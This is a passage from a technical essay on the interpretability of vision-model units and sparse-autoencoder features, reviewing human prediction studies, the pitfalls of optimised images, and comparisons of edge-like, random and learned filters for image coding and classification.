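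To test whether later layers can use the whole family of curve neurons or only the ten preferred orientations, an experimenter could take a photograph with a curve at one orientation, replace the activations in 3b with those for an orientation between two preferred ones, and record how later layers respond. If they respond as they do to a real curve at that orientation, they can use the whole family. The experimenter should also try a simple average of two detectors' patterns. For orientations far apart, this average resembles two faint curves rather than one curve in between, so the two possibilities predict different responses. The weights of later neurons would also be evidence, since a neuron that uses position in the family should have weights that change smoothly from one orientation to the next.

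An easier control would be to build artificial activations from ten independent curve detectors and many unrelated units, then train a block-sparse dictionary on them. If the dictionary also puts all ten in one block, finding a single block in InceptionV1 is not evidence against separate detectors.

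## Whether people can predict a unit's behaviour from its picture

Drawing curves, making contribution images and setting weights by hand is a lot of work for ten neurons, which researchers had already picked out as readable. Another test takes less work and can be used on any unit. Researchers show people some pictures of the unit and ask which of two new images will activate it more.

### Choosing between two photographs

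Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A unit here is one filter's response averaged over the whole image. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly, and on the other side nine that activate it least. In the middle were two photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and participants had to pick the one that activates it strongly.

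Someone who guesses is right half the time, so the chance level is 50%. If participants know the answer on a share k of the trials and guess on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

If guesses are right half the time, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to knowing the answer on 60% of the trials and guessing on the rest. The number of trials also matters, because someone who guesses 45 times can easily score anywhere from 35% to 65%.

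In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as reference images and 82% with optimised images. With no reference images, they were close to chance. By the formula, they knew the answer on 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with optimised images. Optimised images were clearly informative, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had meant as a simple baseline, were better.

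The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and 80 units. Laypeople did about as well as experts. With the same arrangement of reference images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for optimised images. With only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for optimised images. Readers may therefore learn much less from a figure that prints one picture per unit than from one that prints nine, along with images that leave the unit inactive.

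The test images are photographs, which could give photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural images, and that advocates of optimised images see it as an advantage that these images are free of natural constraints. I find this reply convincing for that practical purpose, but it doesn't settle whether optimised images are better at separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies it.

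### Covering part of a photograph

Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit responds to. An optimised image is supposed to contain only what drives the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to predict how changing an image would affect the unit's response.

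The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a flat square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and used 18 units from nine layers of InceptionV1.

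Accuracy was 60% without any reference images and about 67% with optimised ones. It was also 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, also took it and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

Participants who knew nothing about the unit could score 60% because a strongly activating photograph often has an obvious main object, and covering that object often lowers the activation. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63%, and so does choosing the copy whose square hides less contrast. Participants who saw the reference images therefore did only about four points better than a rule that ignores the unit.

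The scores were low partly because the task was hard. A square of fixed size may cover much besides the relevant feature, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares' effects differed more. But these difficulties were the same for every kind of reference image, so the experiment is decent evidence that optimised images give people no special insight into causes, at least for this kind of change.

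### Comparing networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again used the choice between two photographs, this time on nine networks. They tested 767 units on more than 1,900 people, who gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The smallest network, InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some networks were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million.

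With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some newer ones were slightly harder. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for all seven convolutional networks. The other two networks were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The researchers did not use optimised images for these two because there was no generally accepted way to generate such images for vision transformers.

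An accuracy of 80% may be less impressive than it sounds, because the chance level may be higher than 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the task on two of these networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

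The participants could still use the images that leave the unit inactive. If those images and one of the two test photographs show corn, the other photograph is probably the answer, whatever the unit responds to. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants had said that such images were important for their decisions.

The original accuracies were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 is further above its baseline. But subtraction is only one possible correction. If people can find the answer either by elimination or by recognising what the unit responds to, and the two routes succeed independently, then by the formula above recognition succeeds on about 57% of the trials for both networks. The control shows convincingly that raw accuracies overstate what people understand, but it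 doesn't show which network is easier to understand.

### What a unit does at moderate activations

Borowski and colleagues drew their strongly activating test photographs from the 110, out of 50,000, that activated a unit most. They chose such extremes to measure the best performance people could achieve, and warned that accuracy might be lower for less extreme images.

In the 2023 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two networks, keeping the same reference images but using test photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's range. Even in the mildest version, where the more strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than 99% of photographs did, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with optimised images. The units that people predicted well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted well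 in the harder versions.

Part of the drop is unsurprising, because the two test photographs now differ less in activation. But the strongest images can also hide most of what a unit does. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to dogs' heads, which appear in one photograph in a thousand, and with 2 to grass, which appears in one in ten:

| Content | Share of photographs | Response | Contribution to the average response |
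|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 |
| Grass | 10% | 2 | 0.20 |

Grass accounts for 95% of the unit's total output, but the nine photographs that produce its strongest responses would all show dogs' heads, so a viewer would probably call it a dog detector. Whether that name is wrong depends on the next layer. Only the dogs matter if a cut-off there removes every response below 5, but grass has most of the influence if the layer adds up its inputs.

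Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair because a unit's moderate responses might come from a different behaviour than its strong ones. They found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the strong and moderate images probably reflect the same behaviour. This is weak evidence, because two causes with broad, overlapping ranges of response can also produce a single smooth peak. If moderate responses do have another cause, that is a reason to distrust the name given to the unit rather than the test.

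A better figure would include images from the whole range, as Cammarata and colleagues did for neuron 379. Random samples from a few fixed levels, such as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, would be enough to show the grass.

### When an optimised image misleads

Another problem with optimised images is that they can fall outside the range of ordinary images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that such images are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead.

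A made-up unit shows how this can happen. Let c be how well an image matches a curve and n how well it matches a certain fine texture, and let the unit's response be

c + ReLU(10n − 5)

If n never exceeds 0.4 in photographs, the second term is always zero there, and the unit acts as a pure curve detector. But optimising over all images with c² + n² = 1 gives n = 0.995 and c = 0.1, where the response is about 5, compared with 1 for a perfect curve. The optimised image is almost all texture. It correctly shows the unit's maximum but doesn't show how the unit behaves on photographs.

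Measurements by Borowski and colleagues support this concern. Their optimised images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. When they stopped the optimisation at the level that photographs reach, the images had much less colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features. So the patterns that people recognise in optimised images appear at activations that photographs don't produce. The network may still process the two kinds of image in the same way, but this can't be assumed.

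The best defence of optimised images is that they often agree with other evidence. They raised people's accuracy from near chance to 82% in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, and for the curve neurons they matched the photographs, the drawn stimuli and the weights. This supports using them to form a hypothesis about a unit, but testing that hypothesis requires other evidence.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

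All these studies tested a network's own units. Many researchers now expect SAE features to be easier to interpret than neurons, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Colin and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the last layer of six vision transformers. They tested between 500 and 1,300 features per network, chosen for their importance in how the network classified particular photographs, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

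They also replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants saw an optimised image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature responds in those photographs. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words.

The score for a click depends on p, the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and on m, the same share for the average heatmap value:

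score = p/(2m) if p < m, and 0.5 + (p − m)/(2(1 − m)) otherwise

A click on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks score 0.75 − m/2 on average, where m is the fraction of pixels below the average value. This equals 0.5 only if half of the pixels are below the average. For a feature confined to a small spot, m might be 0.8, and random clicks would score 0.35.

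The table gives the click scores in per cent, how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were (1 means identical), and people's confidence in their descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Network | Trained with | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
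| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four networks are about the same size as ViT-B, but people understood the features of all four less well. Category labels are a plausible reason, since people chose the categories. The selection of features may have widened the gap, because Colin and colleagues ranked features by their importance for telling ImageNet categories apart.

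DINOv2 has the highest confidence and the lowest scores in the other two columns. People's sense of having understood a feature was a poor guide to whether they could locate it or agree on what it was, so judging a dictionary by looking at it can be misleading.

Networks whose features respond in small, well-defined regions scored higher on both tasks. Colin and colleagues measured this concentration by applying Hoyer's sparseness formula to the heatmaps. Its rank correlation with the click score was 0.91, but across only six networks. The scoring formula is unlikely to explain the correlation, since random clicks score lower for concentrated features. But a compact feature is easier to point at, and the heatmaps had shown participants where to look. In the 2023 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a neuron's activation is and how well people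 predict it. The benefit may therefore be specific to SAE features or to tasks that show people where a feature responds.

The click task also tests only half of what a name should predict, since it measures where a feature responds but not whether it responds at all. Someone who knows that a feature responds to wheels could score well without knowing that it does not respond to bicycle wheels.

### Replacing the participants

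Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about 25,000 dollars. Because of this expense, several groups have tried to automate the judgement and check the result against people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one measure of how clearly a unit's images share a theme and another of whether they contain several distinct themes. It also describes user studies that compare such measures with human perception.

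Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a method from research on language models to SAE features of images:

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and let a captioning model describe every square.
2. Give a language model the captions and the feature's activations for five strongly activating images, and ask what the feature responds to.
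3. Give it the captions of five other strongly activating images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in every square.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Sixteen people did a version of the same task for two features, with images instead of captions. Across 14 images, the correlation between the automated scores and the human ones was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The relationship could therefore be anything from weak to very strong, and two features cannot represent a dictionary of thousands.

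The language model also did better than the people. It scored 0.66 on a feature for branches and 0.88 on one for water, while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. An automated score may therefore show that a short description predicts a feature well, but it does not measure how well people can predict the feature.

Chiaburu and colleagues then scored 27 combinations of SAE, network and image collection. The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and did not correlate with the monosemanticity score, an existing measure based on how similar a feature's activating images are. Other researchers had also validated that score with people, so two measures can each be validated against human judgement and still give different results about which dictionaries are readable. A low score on Chiaburu and colleagues' measure is also hard to interpret, because the captions may omit what the feature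 responds to.

### Which results apply to first-layer filters

None of these accuracies describes the edge, spot and colour filters of a first layer. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first convolutional layers because researchers can interpret those more directly by inspecting the filters. If a filter computes a weighted sum of pixels, its encoding weights determine every response, and the optimised image is the filter itself. The texture example cannot arise for such a filter, because it needs a second term that is active only outside the range of photographs.

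But people do not calculate a filter's response pixel by pixel when they look at its picture. Suppose the filter is a vertical edge with norm 1. A faint vertical edge of contrast 1 gives a response of 1, while a slanted edge that overlaps the filter by 0.5 gives 1.5 if its contrast is 3. Someone who goes by resemblance would wrongly expect the vertical edge to give the stronger response. This conflict between resemblance and response is rare among the strongest responses, because those patches have both high contrast and a good match. It becomes common at moderate responses, so the bias from showing only the strongest images affects simple filters too.

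*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) provides indirect evidence about early layers. The study replaced the participants in the forced-choice task with an automatic measure of how similar two images look. The measure's results matched people's choices for the early layers of ResNet-50 but were less accurate for later layers. People may therefore rely mostly on visual resemblance for early units, but have to recognise what differing images have in common for later ones.

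In a sparse code, you can't predict a unit's response from its picture alone, even in the first layer, because the units compete and each response depends on the rest of the dictionary. No one in these studies was asked to predict the coefficients of a sparse code learned from image patches, although the experiment would be easy to run.

### What a unit's output drives

Someone who could predict every response of a unit might still not know its role in the network. Lehky and Sejnowski raised this objection earlier about their own model, whose units looked like edge and bar detectors but helped to measure curvature. *Neural network model of visual cortex for determining surface curvature from images* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1990) gives a fuller account of the task. The network was shown elliptic paraboloids, which are smooth domes or bowls. It had to work out their orientation and their two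 principal curvatures, the strongest and weakest bending at a point, regardless of the direction of the light.

A simplified calculation suggests why edge-shaped and bar-shaped receptive fields are useful for this. Take a matte surface whose height at horizontal position u is ½κu², where κ is the curvature. Let the light have a component a from the side and b from the front. For gentle slopes, the brightness is approximately

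b − aκu − ½bκ²u²

A filter that is light on one side and dark on the other measures the u term, which changes steadily from one side to the other. A bar-shaped filter measures the u² term, which changes symmetrically from the middle towards both sides. The filters measure these terms even though the image contains no edge or bar.

The edge filter's response is proportional to aκ, so a curvature of 0.1 with a side light of 0.6 gives the same response as a curvature of 0.2 with a side light of 0.3. A later stage has to combine several units to separate the surface from the light. For example, dividing the bar filter's response by the average brightness removes b and leaves a value proportional to κ². The trained network may not have used this calculation, but it shows how an "edge detector" can help measure something unrelated to edges.

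What is missing is the unit's projective field, its connections to later stages. If hⱼ is the response of unit j, and a later unit k adds up its inputs as

yₖ = vₖ₁h₁ + vₖ₂h₂ + …

then the projective field of unit j is the list of weights v₁ⱼ, v₂ⱼ and so on. An engineer could copy the same edge unit into two networks and connect it to a curvature estimate in one and to an outline detector in the other. Its receptive field, its strongest photographs and people's accuracy in a forced-choice task would be identical in both. The argument holds for first-layer filters as much as for deeper units.

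An SAE feature's basis function, the pattern that its output adds to the reconstruction, is a limited kind of projective field. When the SAE describes a layer of a trained network, the later layers determine what effect that pattern has. Colin and colleagues partly addressed this by selecting features according to their estimated contribution to the network's classification, but they did not ask participants what that contribution was. To find a feature's role, an experimenter has to change its activation and record what happens in the later layers. The occlusion task instead changed the photograph and recorded the unit's response.

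## Whether readable filters encode or classify images better

Researchers can test a whole dictionary without knowing what any single unit does. They replace the readable filters with unreadable ones, keep the rest of the system fixed, and measure how much worse it codes or classifies images. In coding with linear filters, oriented edge filters were only about 3% better than random decorrelating filters. In image classifiers from around 2011, random patches from the training photographs did nearly as well as learned dictionaries.

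### Oriented filters against random ones

Eichhorn and colleagues made an unusually careful comparison of how well filters code images. They drew about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels, in colour and in grey, from the Bristol photographs in which Wachtler, Lee and Sejnowski had found chromatic edges. They set aside each patch's average brightness, then compared four sets of filters that all remove the correlations between pairs of coefficients.

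Apart from scale, sets of filters that decorrelate image patches differ only in how they rotate the whitened patches. ICA's rotation gives oriented edges, while a random one gives filters with no recognisable pattern, so comparing the two shows how much the filters' visible shape adds beyond decorrelation. PCA and ICA filters were both colour-opponent, so they differ in location and orientation, not colour.

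The first measure is the multi-information, which is what ICA tries to minimise:

I = h(s₁) + h(s₂) + … + h(sₙ) − h(s)

Here h is the entropy, s₁ to sₙ are the coefficients, and h(s) is their joint entropy. The multi-information I is the number of extra bits needed to describe each coefficient separately, and it is zero only if they are independent. For example, two Gaussian pixels with a correlation of 0.9 have a multi-information of about 1.2 bits. Because h(s) is hard to estimate, Eichhorn and colleagues scaled every transformation to keep h(s) the same, so they only had to compare the entropies of the individual coefficients.

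The second measure, the average log-loss, treats each set of filters as a probability model of patches. The model assumes that the coefficients are independent, and the log-loss is the average of −log₂ p(x) over patches that the researchers did not use for fitting. A lower value means that the model gives real patches a higher probability. The table gives both measures in bits per coefficient:

| Filters | Redundancy removed, colour | Redundancy removed, grey | Log-loss, colour | Log-loss, grey |
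|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random decorrelating | 4.07 | 3.13 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Symmetric whitening | 4.13 | 3.15 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| PCA | 4.13 | 3.16 | 1.87 | 1.90 |
| ICA | 4.20 | 3.20 | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| None (contrast model) | – | – | 1.67 | 1.65 |

ICA removed more redundancy than the random filters, but the difference was only 3.2% of ICA's total reduction for colour images and 2.4% for grey. Symmetric whitening, whose filters are round, achieved nearly half of the colour gain. ICA's advantage stayed at about 3% for larger patches. Eichhorn and colleagues also gave ICA the best possible chance by refining its filters with the same family of distributions they used for the evaluation.

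### A better fit without any filters

The last row of the table shows a model with only two parameters. It assumes that the probability of a whitened patch depends only on the patch's length as a vector, which is roughly its overall contrast, and it describes the lengths by a gamma distribution. Rotating the vector doesn't change its length, so the choice of filters doesn't affect the probabilities. This contrast model still fits better than ICA, which has more than 10,000 parameters for colour patches. Its improvement in log-loss over random filters was 1.7 times as large as ICA's for colour and 3.3 times as large for grey.

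A likely reason is that contrast varies so much between patches. Nearly all coefficients are small in a patch of sky, while many are large at once in a patch of foliage, and no rotation can remove this dependence.

Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed that the ICA coefficients depend on one another by shuffling each coefficient separately across the patches, which keeps its distribution but removes its dependence on the others. They then converted the shuffled coefficients into responses of the random filters. On real patches, the distribution of these responses has a sharp peak and long tails. After shuffling, it became almost Gaussian, whereas it would have stayed the same if the ICA coefficients had been independent.

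This is strong evidence against the idea that orientation is the key to removing redundancy, at least with linear filters. Orientation may still help once contrast is accounted for. In preliminary work, Eichhorn and colleagues found that combining oriented filters with contrast normalisation improved results by about 10%, but normalisation alone was only 2% worse.

### Bits against reconstruction error

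Unlike these two measures, a rate-distortion curve takes into account which errors matter in the reconstructed image. It plots how many bits a code uses against its reconstruction error. Eichhorn and colleagues rounded every coefficient to evenly spaced values, calculated how many bits the rounded values take to store, and measured the squared pixel error.

PCA with patterns of length 1 did best. ICA with basis functions of equal length needed up to 1 bit more per coefficient for the same error. When all coefficients instead had equal variance, PCA and ICA performed almost identically, and both did worse than before.

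ICA does worse than PCA here because its basis functions overlap. Rounding two coefficients divides the possible patches into cells, and the error is the average squared distance from the centre of a cell. When two patterns are at right angles, a cell of area 1 is a square, and the error is 0.17. For the vertical and tilted edges from the earlier example, which overlap by 0.8, a cell of the same area is a long rhombus, and the error is 0.28. PCA is the only decorrelating transformation whose patterns are all at right angles in the original pixels.

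The result is therefore evidence against using linear edge filters to compress images. It is weaker evidence about vision because, as Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge, squared pixel error is probably a poor measure of what an animal needs to see. However, they also found that patches generated from the ICA model look no more natural than those from the model with random filters.

### Why earlier studies found larger gains

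In 1999, Michael Lewicki and Bruno Olshausen reported that learned filters were 15–20% better than traditional ones. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that the images in that study had already passed through a filter that removes many of the pairwise correlations, which makes any further gain look bigger. For the grey patches in the table, ICA gained 0.077 bits out of a total of 3.2. If preprocessing had already removed 2.8 bits, the same gain would be 19% of what was left.

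A second disagreement remains unexplained. Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski reported an advantage of about 20% for grey images and more than 100% for colour, using the same photographs. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce this or find the cause, because it was unclear how the earlier team had made its estimates. The smaller figures from Eichhorn and colleagues are more credible, because their estimators gave correct results on artificial data and they published their code.

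Those figures apply only to linear codes with as many filters as dimensions, not to overcomplete codes like Olshausen and Field's. Lewicki and Olshausen found no rate-distortion advantage for overcomplete codes, but as of the 2009 study nobody had compared an overcomplete model with plain ICA on log-loss.

Photographs may contain much structure beyond pairwise correlations, even though ICA's gain is small. One estimate put that structure at a fifth of the pairwise redundancy, and another put it above the pairwise redundancy. If the second is closer to the truth, linear edge filters capture only a small part of that structure.

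### Dictionaries of random patches

A code can waste bits and still be good for recognising objects. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested this by separating two choices that researchers usually make together, how to learn the dictionary and how to use it to turn a patch into coefficients. They combined nine kinds of dictionary with several encoders on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

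Each dictionary had 1,600 elements for whitened patches of 6 by 6 pixels. The encoder processed every position in a photograph, the system averaged the responses over each quarter of the image, and a linear classifier chose the category. One encoder was the full sparse coding search. Another was the soft threshold described earlier, which involves no competition between units. The table gives part of the results, as the percentage of images classified correctly in cross-validation:

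| Dictionary | Its usual encoder | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random patches from photographs | 76.0 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Learned with one active element per patch | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Learned with up to ten active elements | 75.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

With the soft threshold as the encoder, replacing random patches with a sparse coding dictionary raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Changing the encoder could matter much more. The dictionary learned with one active element gained 7.5 points, with the same filters, when the soft threshold replaced its usual encoder. On the separate test images, random patches with the soft threshold reached 79.1%, and sparse coding for both the dictionary and the encoder reached 78.8%.

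A random patch, unlike random noise, is a real piece of a photograph and may contain an edge, a bit of texture or several things at once. Noise did clearly worse, by about 5 points with the soft threshold. This suggests that a dictionary benefits from resembling the images, but that sorting their content into clean, nameable edges adds little.

Two other image collections gave similar results. On NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys, random patches reached 95.0% accuracy with the sparse coding encoder, compared with 94.1% for a sparse coding dictionary and 93.8% for noise. On Caltech-101, random patches and learned dictionaries both reached 72.6%, and noise reached 67.2%. The Caltech-101 inputs were hand-designed summaries of local edge directions instead of pixels, so the dictionary elements were not pictures.

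Coates and Ng suggest that a dictionary mainly has to cover the range of inputs, so that every patch has a few elements similar to it. With 1,600 elements for 108 dimensions, random sampling covers the range well enough. They expect learning to matter more in small dictionaries. Increasing the dictionary to 6,000 elements, learned with the one-element method, raised test accuracy to 81.5%. Coates, Lee and Ng similarly argue in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* that the number of units may matter as much as the learning algorithm.

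Sparse coding had a clear advantage as an encoder when labels were scarce. On STL-10, described as having 100 labelled examples per training set, it reached 59.0% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for the soft threshold.

### Noise filters that prefer gratings

Even noise can make a useful filter if the rest of the system is suitable. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied units that apply one filter at every position in a region, square the responses and add them up. If the filter wraps around at the borders, the response is proportional to

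Σ |F(k)|² |X(k)|²

where F(k) and X(k) are the strengths of frequency k in the filter and in the image. For an image of fixed total energy, the sum is largest when all the energy is at the filter's strongest frequency. The best image is therefore a sine wave. Its phase doesn't appear in the formula, so the wave can be in any position. Saxe and colleagues prove that a sine wave is also close to the best image without the wrapping.

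A unit built from a noise filter can respond selectively to gratings and tolerate shifts. Someone who saw only the filter's weights would not guess either property.

Saxe and colleagues then compared random and trained filters in 11 variants of this system. On a grey version of CIFAR-10, the best trained system reached 59.5% accuracy, the best random one 53.2%, and a classifier that used the raw pixels 28.2%. Random filters therefore provided about four fifths of the improvement over raw pixels. Training improved every variant, but many trained systems did worse than random ones with a different filter size or pooling area. Training also included a final stage with labels, so the 6.3-point gap between the best trained and random systems does not measure the value of unsupervised filters alone.

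### Filters that are readable by design

Unlike these two comparisons, *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit) includes hand-made filters. It compares filters learned with a sparseness penalty, random filters, and a standard hand-made set of 48 edges, bars, spots and centre-surround patterns. The learned filters did best and the hand-made ones came close. A fuller account, *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification* (Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues, 2014), gives accuracies of 67.2% for the learned filters and 66.2% for the hand-made ones on reduced grey CIFAR-10 images.

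The hand-made filters needed whitened images to do this well. Without whitening, they scored more than 10 points lower, which was worse than random filters with whitened images. In this system, preprocessing affected the score more than whether the filters were recognisable.

Making the code sparse also reduced accuracy on images with slight noise. Multiplying by the learned filters at every position gave 69.4%, while a sparse code with 11% of its coefficients active gave 54.4%. A moderately sparse code helped only on images with strong random noise, where it raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.5%. A code with few active units is easier for people to describe, but here it discarded information that the classifier needed.

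This seems to contradict Coates and Ng, who found that a soft threshold helped. Rigamonti and colleagues ran Coates and Ng's code and found that removing the threshold lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 75.8%. They attribute the threshold's benefit to redundancy, because overlapping patches describe the same pixels many times and the threshold removes the weak responses. When they extracted features convolutionally, the threshold no longer helped.

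### Starting from unsupervised filters

Unsupervised filters can also serve as a starting point for training with labels. Jarrett and colleagues compared several starting points on Caltech-101 in their paper, which they wrote in 2011. All the systems in this table have two stages, the same encoder and the same pooling:

| How the filters were learned | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised only | 60.4 |
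| Labels only, from a random start | 63.3 |
| Unsupervised, then labels | 66.4 |
| Unsupervised with an added reward for separating categories, then labels | 68.7 |

Unsupervised pretraining added about 3 points to training with labels, but only 0.8 points, which is within the stated uncertainty, when the system used a simpler encoder and pooling at several scales. Jarrett and colleagues improved that simpler system more by starting from random filters and penalising large outputs during training with labels. This raised accuracy to 69.0%, close to the 70.6% of their best and much more complicated system. The first-layer filters were still edge detectors, and although they were somewhat noisier than those in the best system, accuracy was only slightly lower.

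Untrained filters did far worse on CIFAR-10, reaching 47.5% accuracy, and training with labels raised this to 70.5%. The system had only 64 first-stage outputs, compared with the 1,600 dictionary elements Coates and Ng used, so the result fits their expectation that learning matters more when there are few filters.

All these systems come from the years around AlexNet, after which deep networks trained with labels became the standard for image classification. These systems' accuracies are now useful only for comparing filters.

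### Sparse autoencoder features and simple probes

Researchers now ask this question about probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to detect a property of the input, such as the topic of a text. A probe usually takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a cut-off. If SAE features match the concepts a network uses, a probe built from a few of them might do better than the usual kind.

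*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) addresses the question with a case study of such sparse probes. Its scores show how much a comparison can depend on the dataset. On one dataset, eight of nine scores are 1.000 and the ninth is 0.991, so no method can show much advantage. On another, the scores range from 0.551 to 0.856. Averaging over many easy datasets could therefore hide a real difference between methods, and picking a few hard datasets after seeing the results could exaggerate one.

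An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack. They can only make it easier to use. Since the SAE rebuilds the activations as x ≈ Df + b, any weighted sum of activations is also approximately a weighted sum of features:

w·x ≈ (Dᵀw)·f + w·b

A probe with access to all the features can therefore match the usual probe, except where the property depends on the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct.

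One possible explanation is the cut-off in each feature. On the earlier circle, a curve at angle θ produces the activations (cos θ, sin θ). If an image without a curve produces (0, 0), no weighted sum of the two activations can separate images with a curve from those without, because curves at opposite angles average to (0, 0). With four features that respond to the angles 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and with negative responses set to zero, the sum of the responses is at least 1 for every curve and 0 without one.

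But this success doesn't require the right features. Squaring the two activations and adding them works as well, and so does a large enough set of random directions with the same cut-off. A fair comparison must therefore include simple non-linear probes and random dictionaries, as Coates and Ng compared learned filters with random patches.

Sparse features may also help when labels are few, as sparse coding did for Coates and Ng. A probe on thousands of activations has more weights than labelled examples and can easily fit chance patterns, while a probe on one well-matched feature has very few weights to fit. But choosing that feature also takes labels. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, each active on a random half of the examples. With 10 labelled examples, about 10 features will match the labels perfectly by chance. With 20, the expected number falls to 0.01.

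If SAE features fail to beat good baselines, we lose one argument that they match the network's own concepts, but this doesn't show that they are wrong. A feature can track curves at 45 degrees exactly and still help little in recognising clocks, because other activations carry more information about clocks. Similarly, photographs contain edges even though Eichhorn and colleagues' contrast model fits patches better than ICA does.

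If the SAE did better, that would not show that people had named its features correctly either. Saxe and colleagues' noise filters were useful although nobody could interpret them, and a classifier that uses a feature's responses doesn't use the name people give it. Probing accuracy also doesn't measure how well SAEs suggest properties that nobody had thought to label, a use for which they may be better suited than probes. To train a probe, researchers must already know which property to look for and have labelled examples of it.

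## Which filters survive controls and repeated training

Scores for coding and classification measure how useful a dictionary is, but not where its patterns come from. To investigate that, researchers can remove the edges from the images, or part of the learning from the method, and see whether the same result appears. They can also repeat the training from a different random start. Many kinds of sparse learning produce edge filters, but an individual filter or SAE feature may not reappear in a new run.

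### Removing the edges from the images

Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). A program randomises the phases by splitting a photograph into these waves, shifting each one by a random amount, and adding them back together. The result looks like clouds, with the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail but no edges.

PCA cannot detect this change because, as explained earlier, it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. For a row of n pixels with its ends joined, the average product of two pixels d steps apart is proportional to

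Σ |X(k)|² cos(2πkd/n)

where |X(k)| is the amplitude of wave k. The phases do not appear in the formula. Two rows of four pixels give an example:

| | Single spot | Spread-out pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Amplitude at every frequency | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of products, one or two pixels apart | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 16 | 4 |

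Only the last line distinguishes the rows, and PCA doesn't use it, so a collection of shifted spots has the same principal components as a collection of shifted spread-out patterns.

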